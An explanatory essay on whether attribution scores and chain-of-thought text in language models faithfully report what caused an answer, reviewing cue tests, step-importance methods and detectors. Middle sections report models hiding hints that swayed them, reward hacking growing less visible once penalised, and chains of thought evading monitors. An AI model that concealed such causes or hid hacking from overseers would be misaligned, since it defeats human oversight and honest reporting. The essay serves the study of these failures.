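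Under these assumptions, a reviewer who uses the scores to decide whether a small increase in some feature would raise the output does no better, in the worst case, than tossing a coin. The reviewer's accuracy when the output would rise and accuracy when it would not then add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. Interpreting the scores differently does not help, because models with opposite behaviour near the input can have identical scores.

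This is a worst-case result, so scores may still be informative about a particular trained model. It also has clear exceptions. In a linear model, which adds up its features with fixed weights, behaviour near the input is the same as behaviour everywhere else. If the features are independent, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP score is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, so a reviewer who knows that distance can recover the weight. For very small changes to the input of any smooth model, the plain gradient at that input directly gives the effect on the output. The theorem does not apply to leave-one-out, which is not complete, and whose score correctly measures only the effect of removing one part.

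For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating precisely what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on the relevant inputs. A reviewer with access to the model can change seven years to eight and rerun it to see whether an eighth year would help an applicant. I think this is the more useful half of the paper, because reviewers often use attribution scores for questions that a few reruns would answer.

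### Agreement with people and with the model's own choices

Another way to judge attributions is to compare them with the words people pick as reasons for a label. Researchers call these words a rationale, and a language model can also produce one when asked which words mattered.

In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) made this comparison for four open models. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On English film reviews, three of the models' word choices agreed with people's at 0.53 to 0.60, while the fourth model, Mixtral, reached 0.32 to 0.35. They computed the attributions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network to the input. The attributions' agreement with people and with the models'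 own rationales was mostly around zero.

Attributions can be right despite low agreement. Brandl and Eberle found that masking the selected words lowered the probability of the model's answer by comparable amounts for all three kinds of selection. The tokens with the highest attributions were typically in the task instructions, outside the text that people had marked. The models may well have relied on those instructions, but a person explaining why a review is positive would not cite them.

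Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, found a similar gap in agreement. One of their tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The words GPT-4-Turbo chose scored about 55 out of 100 for overlap with the words people chose. Attributions from three smaller models scored between 31 and 49, and random words scored about 27.

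At first, two of the models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, changed their answer in less than 3 percent of cases even when Fayyaz and colleagues masked every word of both sentences. The models were answering from the instructions and largely ignoring the sentences. The test became more informative after the models were trained further on the task. For Llama-3-8B, masking the words with the highest gradient-based scores then changed 55 to 56 percent of answers, compared with 47 to 51 percent for the words the model itself chose and 37 percent for random words. Masking the words people had chosen changed the most answers, 62 percent, so on this task people's choices were a better guide to the model's behaviour than either the model's own choices or the gradient-based scores. People's choices also had the largest effect on a second task, with medical biographies, but there the model's own choices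 had a slightly larger effect than the words with the highest gradient-based scores.

A more recent comparison favours attributions over the models' own rankings, by a margin that varies a lot. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked IBM's small model Granite-3.3-8B to rank the parts of news articles by their importance to its summaries. In the deletion test on one set of articles, its rankings scored 9.5, against about 19 for MExGen with access to probabilities. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 scored 10.5 on those articles, against 12.3 to 12.7 for MExGen working from text alone. On a second set, DeepSeek-V3's rankings tied with leave-one-out at 13.5, and C-LIME reached 14.1. Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis compared models' chosen keywords with the passages that masking had identified. On a scale of 0 to 1, the match was 0.65 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for GPT-4o. That comparison used only 62 questions, and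 a single keyword anywhere in a sufficient passage earned half the marks. Models have improved a lot since these tests, so the size of any remaining gap is uncertain.

### Attribution to training data

Some methods trace an output to the training documents that a fact or phrase came from, rather than to parts of the prompt. Influence functions estimate how an output would change if one training document had counted slightly more or less during training. An early example that Nguyen cites, by Koh and Liang in 2017, finds the training documents that most influenced a single prediction. Checking such an estimate properly would mean retraining the model without the document, which is feasible for a small model but far too expensive for a large one. Text-matching tools such as OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its open OLMo models, search the training data for passages that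 match the output word for word. Anyone can check the match, but it does not show that this document caused the output. If the same sentence appears in many other documents, removing one would probably change nothing, just as removing one sentence changed nothing in the first museum prompt. A search that finds no match does not rule out influence from training, since a model can restate what it learned in new words. Both approaches also require access to the training data, which most companies do not publish.

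## Whether written reasoning reports what caused the answer

Many models write out reasons before they answer. Suppose the company in the hiring example has its model write a chain of thought for each application. For Hale, the model writes that other applicants have more relevant experience and concludes "reject". The chain of thought never mentions the career break, yet deleting the break still changes the answer to "advance".

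The model computes its answer partly from this text, so the sentence about experience may have contributed to the rejection. But the break may also have influenced the answer directly, or led the model to write unfavourable sentences. In either case, the text omits a cause that Hale would want to know. To measure how often such omissions happen, researchers create cases in which they know a cause because they planted it.

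### The cue test

In a cue test, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model's reasoning admits that the hint had an influence. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, meaning models that write long chains of thought and that anyone can download. The steps were:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, picked at random. One hint says that a Stanford professor believes the answer is, for example, C.
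3. Keep the case only if the answer has changed and the new answer is the hinted one.
4. Check whether the reasoning in the hinted run acknowledges the hint.

The acknowledgement rate is the share of kept cases that pass the last check. Young calls it the faithfulness rate, but it covers only one cause of the answer, the hint. A chain of thought that acknowledges the hint may still be wrong about everything else.

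The whole test depends on the third step, a counterfactual edit. This step is imperfect because almost any added text can change an unstable answer, and some of the changed answers will match the hint by chance. One of Young's hints only reordered the options so that the target came first. The answer changed to the target in 186 of nearly 6,000 runs, about 3 percent, few enough that chance could explain many of them.

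The same step discards every case in which the model keeps its original answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* found that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67 to 76 percent of cases, and that many models failed to mention the cue in these cases too. A cue can influence the model without changing its answer, for instance by raising the probability of the wrong option from 5 to 40 percent.

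The design goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), which tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0. One version of the cue was a pattern in the prompt that always put the correct option in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the models often picked the option in that position and wrote detailed arguments for it, even when that option was wrong, without mentioning the pattern. Cues of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percent.

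The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this result rules out a simple picture in which the question shapes the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer. If similar chains of thought lead to different answers depending on a cue that none of them mentions, the cue must affect the answer by some route other than the written reasoning. The result shows that the text omits a cause of the answer, but leaves open whether the reasons that do appear in the text had an effect.

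*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU, which covers academic subjects from law to chemistry, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so lack of space is an unlikely explanation. Chen and colleagues also tested models that had learned to exploit hints because training rewarded them for it, and these models mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

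### Rates for newer models

Young's 2026 tests gave higher rates of acknowledgment. They used 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA and the same six categories of hint, five of which add text to the prompt. With those five, models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, 39.7 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest, 89.9 percent.

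A model's size barely predicted how often it acknowledged hints. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but they acknowledged 56.3 and 81.0 percent of hints respectively. The kind of hint mattered much more. Models acknowledged 79.4 percent of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5 percent of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

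Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8 percent, compared with the 39 percent that Chen and colleagues had reported for it. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the difference. Comparing the two studies therefore does not establish that reasoning became more honest between 2025 and 2026. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which the same model acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Newer models can also be hard to test. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, from 2025, used clues in the prompt much less often than its predecessors, which leaves fewer changed answers to examine.

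### What counts as a mention

Step 4 requires deciding which sentences count as acknowledging the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. Searching for text patterns such as "the professor suggested" found an acknowledgement in 74.4 percent. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases that matched no pattern raised the figure to 82.6 percent. The 69.7 percent reported above came from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

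The gap between the last two methods depends heavily on the hint:

| Hint | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor believes this is the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Hidden data about the question gives the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

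In a typical disputed case, the model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis of the chemistry, it also arrives at B. The patterns count this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet does not, because the text presents the analysis as the reason for the answer. For the professor hint, 883 cases counted as acknowledgements under the patterns but not under Sonnet, and only 2 went the other way.

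Young considers both readings defensible, and the choice between them depends on the reviewer's purpose. A bare mention is enough to warn a reviewer that the prompt contained a professor's opinion. But in all these cases the model gave a different answer without the professor's opinion, so a chain of thought that attributes the answer to the chemistry alone is misleading about the cause, even if it mentions the professor. Sonnet's standard is therefore closer to faithfulness. Sonnet also made some odd judgements, however, such as accepting a vague reference to the "expected format" as an acknowledgement of the hidden data. Nobody labelled the cases by hand, so there is no independent measure of how often each method went wrong.

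The choice of method also affects which models appear most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve by patterns plus panel but seventh by Sonnet's verdicts, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think moved from ninth to third.

The result also depends on which text the reviewer can see, because some services show only the final response and hide the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched the reasoning and the response separately for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where the model gave the hinted answer. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 percent of cases, in both texts in 32.4 percent and in neither in 11.8 percent. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93 percent of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 responses. The list included common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", so some of the matches in the reasoning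 may have had nothing to do with the hint, but a reviewer who sees only the response will still miss most of the admissions.

### What a rate says about one chain of thought

An acknowledgement rate describes a model's behavior across prompts where a hint changed its answer. A reviewer reading one chain of thought usually doesn't know whether a hint changed that particular answer.

Suppose the company adds a note to each of its 1,000 prompts saying that a recruiter would reject the applicant. In tests, the model's reasoning mentioned the note 70 percent of the time when the note changed the answer and 10 percent of the time when it didn't. A reviewer reads the model's chain of thought for one rejected applicant and finds no mention of the note. How likely is it that the note changed this answer?

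The 70 percent figure cannot settle this, because the answer also depends on how often the note changes answers in general. Call that share b. Among chains that don't refer to the note, the share in which it changed the answer is

0.3b / [0.3b + 0.9(1 − b)].

The table works this out for two values of b.

| | Note changes 100 of 1,000 answers | Note changes 500 of 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Silent chains where the note changed the answer | 30 | 150 |
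| Silent chains where it did not | 810 | 450 |
| Probability that the note changed the answer, given silence | 3.6% | 25% |
| Probability that the note changed the answer, given a mention | 44% | 87.5% |

So we can't tell from the acknowledgement rate alone whether a chain that omits the note is fairly good evidence that the note didn't affect the answer, or no evidence at all. A chain that mentions the note doesn't prove that the note affected the answer either. In the first column, the note made no difference in more than half of the cases where the chain cites it.

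These probabilities describe groups of applicants. At temperature zero, the note either changed a particular applicant's answer or it didn't, and a reviewer with access to the model can find out by deleting the note and running the prompt again. That rerun is more informative about the applicant's case than the acknowledgement rate, which is mainly useful for deciding how far to trust the model's reasoning before looking at any particular case.

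The 70 percent rate applies to recruiters' notes, and nobody has measured a rate for the career break in Hale's case. The 70 percent is a poor estimate for a different cause, because in Young's tests the rate for one kind of hint was more than twice the rate for another. A cue test can only look for a cause that someone has already named, so it wouldn't help a reviewer who had never thought of the career break.

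### Judging one chain at a time

Some researchers have tried to judge whether a single chain of thought is faithful. They often use FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of chains of thought on logic, factual, mathematical and biological questions. Human annotators labelled each chain faithful or unfaithful. The annotators looked mainly for reasoning that justifies an answer the model had already reached, and for chains whose steps don't properly connect the question to the answer.

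Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, built a detector that compares the text with activity inside the network. It works as follows:

1. In each sentence of the reasoning, select a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what came next.
2. Trace which internal features contributed to those tokens.
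3. Build two maps of how the sentences relate to each other, one from the traced features and the other from the model's activations as it processes the written sentences.
4. Measure how badly the two maps match, and flag the chain as unfaithful if the mismatch exceeds a threshold.

Shen and colleagues trained the detector on labelled chains from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Its verdicts matched the annotators' labels in 69 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the subject. The verdicts of a language model that judged only the text matched them in 53 to 74 percent.

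This accuracy is of limited use to a reviewer judging a single chain. If 20 of 100 chains are unfaithful and the detector is right about 75 percent of each kind, it flags 15 unfaithful chains and 20 faithful ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong. The detector also transferred poorly between mathematics and the other subjects, with its score on a combined measure of misses and false alarms falling by more than half in most cases.

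The labels are a more basic problem, because the annotators had no record of what caused each answer and instead applied fixed criteria to signs they could observe. A detector that always agreed with them would reproduce their judgement of which chains look unfaithful, including any mistakes. Planting a hint gives more reliable labels, but only for whether that hint influenced the answer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used no labels and instead intervened on the network. They ran five open models on each question twice, once answering directly and once reasoning first, and identified the internal features active in both runs. They then removed these shared features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Removing the same number of other features, chosen at random, had almost no effect, so the shared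 features did matter to the answer. Yet the chains of thought did not always put the important features into words. The amount of overlap between the two runs also poorly predicted how much the shared features mattered.

This is good evidence that something can be missing from the text, but Wang and colleagues used only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning. Their results are therefore weak evidence about problems that a model can solve only by writing out the steps.

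### The argument that a chain of thought is not an explanation

Barez and colleagues drew on the earlier cue tests and on other evidence to argue against treating a chain of thought as an explanation. By their estimate, 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A chain of thought is a faithful explanation only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and together they disclose the relevant causes.
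2. Chains of thought often fail this standard. Models omit hints that changed their answers. They also make a mistake in one step and then use the correct value later without comment, for instance by calculating the long side of a triangle as 16 and then adding it as 13.
3. These failures have a lasting cause. The network does many computations in parallel and may reach an answer by several routes at once, while a sequence of sentences can follow only one.
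4. An unfaithful chain can be as convincing as a faithful one, so careful reading will not reliably expose it.
5. Therefore a chain of thought is not enough, on its own, to show how a model reached its answer. Anyone who relies on it needs a causal test as well.

The first premise is too strong. It requires the reasoning to be correct as well as accurately reported, so a model that reasoned badly and wrote down exactly what it did would count as unfaithful, even though its report would be the ideal explanation for a developer looking for the source of an error. The requirement that the answer depend on each step is also too strong, because an answer can have backup causes. Lind was rejected for two shortcomings, and an accurate account would name both, although either alone would have been enough for the rejection. Whether an answer stays the same when a single step is removed is a separate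 question with its own methods.

Some of the evidence for the second premise is also weaker than it looks. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internal tracing indicated that the model combined a rough estimate with other calculations, but when asked for its method, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. The model gave that description after answering and did not use it to do the sum, so it is evidence about after-the-fact justifications. The cue tests and the silent corrections bear more directly on chains of thought.

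Taken strictly, the third premise would rule out every readable explanation, since any short text leaves out most of what a network does. Barez and colleagues partly accept this and allow that an incomplete chain can still give useful insight. The cue tests directly support a weaker claim, that chains sometimes leave out causes a reader would care about, and this support doesn't depend on a theory of why that happens.

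These objections don't defeat the conclusion that reading a chain of thought cannot establish that it is complete. That conclusion requires only that some chains omit an important cause and that readers can't tell which ones. The argument doesn't support the stronger claim, suggested by the paper's title, that a chain of thought explains nothing. Barez and colleagues want people to keep using chains of thought for communication and to check them in other ways.

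### When the model has to write to solve the problem

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, replied to this line of research in 2025. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* accepts that chains of thought don't accurately represent every step behind an answer, but argues that most safety work may not need them to. It treats the chain as a scratchpad that helps the model remember and plan, rather than as the model's account of its own reasoning. On this view, an investigator can learn a lot from what the model had to write down.

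A model can follow a hint that gives the answer, such as "the answer is C", without writing anything about it. If the hint is instead a page of code that prints the answer when run, the model may have to work through the code line by line, and if it can't do that within the network's layers, some of the work has to appear in the text. Most cue tests use hints that give the answer directly, which is the easiest kind to use without mentioning it.

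METR tested this by giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion that year. *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) summarises their result as showing that chains of thought are more faithful when the model needs them to complete the task.

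This result is compatible with Barez and colleagues' argument because it concerns different cases and a different standard. METR asked whether a monitor could detect one kind of behaviour, which requires much less than a complete list of causes. A model might need to write out a long calculation to reach its answer, but still choose between two interpretations of the question because of a professor's opinion that it never mentions.

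The reply also helps Hale very little. A model doesn't need written reasoning to mark an applicant down for a career break, just as it doesn't need any to follow a hint that names an option. Many of the influences people worry about in hiring, such as a name or a gap in employment, are this simple. An auditor looking for a complicated plan, such as a coding agent working out how to disable a test, has much better reason to rely on what the model writes.

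Whether a task requires written reasoning depends on the model as well as the task. A reviewer can test this by making the model answer immediately. If its accuracy drops to the level of guessing, it probably needs the text for most of those problems, though perhaps not all. The result can go out of date, because newer models solve more problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

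### Penalising what the model writes

Training can also weaken the link between what a model does and what it writes. A developer who sees cheating in a model's reasoning may be tempted to penalise the model for writing about it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for writing about reward hacking affected the reasoning. Reward hacking is taking a shortcut that earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

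Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Someone who monitored the run only by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

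Google compared this with a similar run in which the process that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions, though two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Barez and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

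## Which reasoning steps the answer depended on

The model's reasoning about Hale left out the career break, but the sentence it wrote about experience may still have contributed to the rejection. An investigator could test this by removing or changing that sentence and checking whether the model still rejects Hale.

A chain of thought can pass on the influence of a cause it doesn't mention. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint from a professor made a small reasoning model more likely to pick a wrong option. For each question, they chose a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, adding the chain one sentence at a time and sampling 100 continuations after each addition. The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the chain, so the answer depended on the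 written reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a simpler check on chains that fail to mention a hint, replacing the whole chain with three dots and seeing whether the answer changes. A change shows that something in the chain mattered, but finding out which step mattered requires more selective interventions.

### Cutting the reasoning short and inserting mistakes

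*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports two early tests on a 175-billion-parameter model. In one, the researchers cut the model's chain of thought after each sentence and made it answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the rest of the chain probably didn't change it. Reasoning changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions.

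In the other test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30 percent of a population owned a TV, and 24 percent of those owners had at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and got 7.2 percent. When the rewritten sentence gave 20 percent instead of 24, the model got 6 percent, which wasn't one of the options, and picked 4.67 percent. The two tests ranked the eight tasks in almost the same order.

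Reasoning can affect answers without improving them much. On a set of logic questions, it raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than those on any other task except algebra. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one, perhaps because the larger model could often answer without writing out any reasoning.

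The chains in these tests averaged four sentences. Current reasoning models can write hundreds of steps, so a result for the whole chain reveals little about any single step.

### Changing a single step

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example in which someone has five apples and buys three more. The model's reasoning correctly reaches a total of 8, and the researchers change that step to say she buys seven and has 12. The model may then continue with 12, continue with 8 as if nothing had changed, or point out that the problem says three and correct the total. The final answer is 8 whether the model ignores the altered step or corrects it, so a reviewer who records only final answers can't tell whether the step affected what the model wrote.

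Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score each step by slightly changing its numbers and making the model answer right after it. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well. If N and S are the resulting changes in the probability of the original answer, the score is

(|N| + |S|) / 2.

N measures whether the step is necessary when the earlier steps are sound, and S measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier steps are unsound. Using both helps with backup causes like Lind's two shortcomings, where changing only one had no effect.

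Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, so changing it moves the probability by at most half a percentage point on average. On competition mathematics problems, nearly 60 percent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35 percent for the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks that looked important.

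Several steps could each score near zero because any one of them can replace the others, so Zhao and colleagues also removed many steps at once. One large model, Nemotron3-Super-120B, kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of its steps but lost accuracy quickly without the highest-scoring ones. This is good evidence that the model didn't need much of the text once it had the rest. But a test that measures the model's answer right after a step will underrate a change of plan, because a change of plan affects the answer through what the model writes next.

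### Resampling from each point

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead let the model finish its reasoning. They generated 100 continuations from just before a sentence and 100 from just after it, then compared the final answers. They counted a continuation from before the sentence only if it replaced that sentence with one that meant something different.

In a comparison on 20 reasoning chains for hard mathematics problems, immediate answering gave the most weight to calculations, while resampling gave more to sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. These results are compatible because the model may need the number a calculation supplies, but may be almost certain to do that calculation once it has adopted a plan.

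Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define a step's importance as its advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning. Let s be the prompt and the reasoning so far, and let a be the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model reaches its original final answer if it continues from s, and Q(s,a) is the probability if it continues from s followed by a. The advantage is

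A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

A step's advantage is positive if the step made the model's answer more likely and negative if the step made it less likely. The same formula can measure progress towards the correct answer instead. Du and colleagues estimate the probabilities by running 50 continuations from each point in the chain.

In one chain for a competition geometry problem, the model twice wondered whether it had made an error. The first time, it suspected the problem setup, and the probability of its final answer didn't move. Later it suspected the coordinates of point A and found a wrong sign. About 52 percent of continuations from before this step reached the final answer (26 of 50), compared with about 94 percent from after it (47 of 50). The advantage was therefore

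0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

The two self-checks read much alike, and a reader would have little reason to expect such different effects.

A change of 42 points is far too large to be due to chance, but comparing 50 runs on each side can miss differences of less than about 28 points. A long chain also offers hundreds of opportunities for false alarms. Du and colleagues therefore look for places where the probability moves from one stable level to another, and they pool the runs from all the steps on each side. They call a step consequential if this analysis gives at least a 95 percent probability that the level changed by more than 10 points at that step. The method can wrongly credit a single step when the probability climbs gradually, as it did in 81 percent of simulations with a steady rise over five steps. They found signs of such gradual changes in at most 13 percent of real chains.

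Consequential steps were rare. They made up 1.8 percent of steps in the main test set for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.5 percent when the model used its longer reasoning mode. Responses to hard problems were more likely to contain at least one. On 100 questions about whether someone had behaved badly, adding an expert's opinion to the prompt reduced the share of responses with a consequential step from 58 percent to 15 percent.

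Repeating this analysis on a chain of 300 steps requires generating about 15,000 continuations. The reviewer must also be able to see the full reasoning and restart the model partway through it.

### Finding the important steps by reading

Du and colleagues tested whether language models, acting as reviewers, could pick out the consequential steps from the text without resampling. They gave the models the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and asked them to estimate the step's advantage. They then ranked the steps by these estimates and scored the rankings from 0 to 1, with higher scores for placing consequential steps near the top.

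The score needs two reference points. The first is the prevalence baseline: a judge that ranks steps at random scores about the same as the share of steps that are consequential, here roughly 0.02. The second is the noise ceiling. Even a judge that ranked steps by their true advantages would score below 1, because the labels come from a limited number of random continuations and some are wrong. To estimate this ceiling, Du and colleagues split the continuations in half and used the estimates from one half to predict the labels from the other, which scored about 0.6. A perfect judge might score somewhat higher, since half the continuations give noisier estimates than all of them.

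The best judge without special training, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065. Training judges on labelled steps helped, but mainly for chains that ended in a wrong answer:

| | Chains with incorrect answers | Chains with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score of trained judges | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling for that score | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Share of the top 0.5% of picks that were consequential | 55–60% | 8–16% |
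| Noise ceiling for that share | 61–62% | 72% |

If a trained judge picks five steps out of 1,000, about three will be consequential when the chains end in incorrect answers, but on average fewer than one when they end in correct answers.

Du and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. In incorrect responses, the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, and a judge can recognise that step without following the reasoning. An obvious mistake may also be easier to spot than the idea that made a solution possible. The judges could see the correct answer, which probably helped them more with spotting mistakes than with spotting good ideas.

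The difference also depends on how importance is defined. When Du and colleagues measured importance by progress towards the correct answer, the trained judges did worse overall, but relative to chance they did at least as well on correct responses as on incorrect ones. None of the judges had more than 32 billion parameters, so stronger models might find more of the important steps. Among the trained judges, though, larger models were little better than the smallest at predicting which steps mattered to the model's own answer.

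### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Sometimes few steps matter because the answer is predictable almost from the start. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning. The first used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the model's activations. The second made the model answer immediately. The third had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and report which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

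On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and immediate answering were accurate long before the text revealed an answer. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three methods started near chance for DeepSeek-R1 and improved at similar rates. The difference between the two sets of questions was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B.

In one MMLU example about the term "New World Order", the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer more than 90 percent probability before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. They suggest that it happens because training rewards correct answers and doesn't reward the model for revealing an answer early, which is a simpler explanation than the model putting on a show.

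However, the text after the probe becomes confident can still matter. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90 percent for one answer, then switched to another after the model considered a difference between Python 2 and Python 3. Reconsiderations, realisations and backtracking were also about twice as common per step in chains where the probe's confidence was not high throughout.

A probe can show that an answer is predictable, but not that the text which follows has no effect. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the text's effect more directly. They found reasoning steps that barely changed the network's internal probability of the correct answer, then replaced the text of those steps. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps hurt accuracy more.

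A self-check that finds nothing wrong leaves the answer unchanged, but the habit of checking may still raise the model's accuracy across many problems. A step's advantage describes its effect in one chain, so it doesn't measure the value of that habit.

### When the tests disagree

Removing a step gives yet another measure. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) sets out a score that removes each of a chain's T steps in turn and averages the change in the probability of the answer:

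(1/T) Σ |P(answer | full chain) − P(answer | chain without step i)|.

Suppose the chain about apples calculates 5 + 3 = 8 and then repeats that she has 8 apples. Removing the calculation changes nothing, because the total is still in the next sentence. Changing the total to 12 and letting the model continue may change the answer. Resampling gives the calculation an advantage of zero if the model was already certain to reach 8. All three results can be right, because the tests measure different things:

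| Test | What it measures | When it can miss a step that mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain and demand an answer | How far the answer has formed by that point | The step prepares for later work |
| Remove the step and keep the rest | Whether the remaining text is enough | Later text repeats the step's content |
| Change the step and continue | Whether the model follows the altered text | The model corrects the change |
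| Resample before and after the step | Whether writing the step changed the likely outcome | The model was almost certain to write it |

Reasoning steps often repeat each other, which makes it hard to test whether the answer depended on a step by removing it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) removes groups of steps because removing one often has no measurable effect.

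Resampling gives a low score to a step the model almost always writes, even when the answer depends heavily on it. Suppose a model writes a certain step in 90 percent of continuations, and reaches its final answer 90 percent of the time with the step and 10 percent without it. Then V(s) is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the advantage is 0.9 − 0.82 = 0.08. Comparing continuations that have the step with those that lack it gives a difference of 0.8. Du and colleagues prove that this difference always equals A / (1 − p), where A is the advantage and p is the probability of writing the step. They regard a low advantage as correct for such a step, since the step adds little to what one could already predict. But a developer who wants to know what would happen without the step needs the larger figure.

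Two ways of changing the same step can also give different results. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B puzzles that required looking up a chain of facts about invented words. They altered one step so that a different, known answer should follow. Editing the text produced that answer in 88.2 percent of cases, while replacing only the activations at that step produced it in 76.9 percent. They conclude that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its own reasoning. But replacing the activations for the original fact in the prompt worked only 83 percent of the time, so part of the gap may reflect the limits of that method.

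No test consistently agrees best with human judgements of faithfulness. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), inserting mistakes agreed better with annotators than early answering did for GPT-4o's reasoning chains on logic questions (kappa of 0.30 against 0.02). For Gemini 2.5 Flash, early answering agreed better (0.13 against 0.06).

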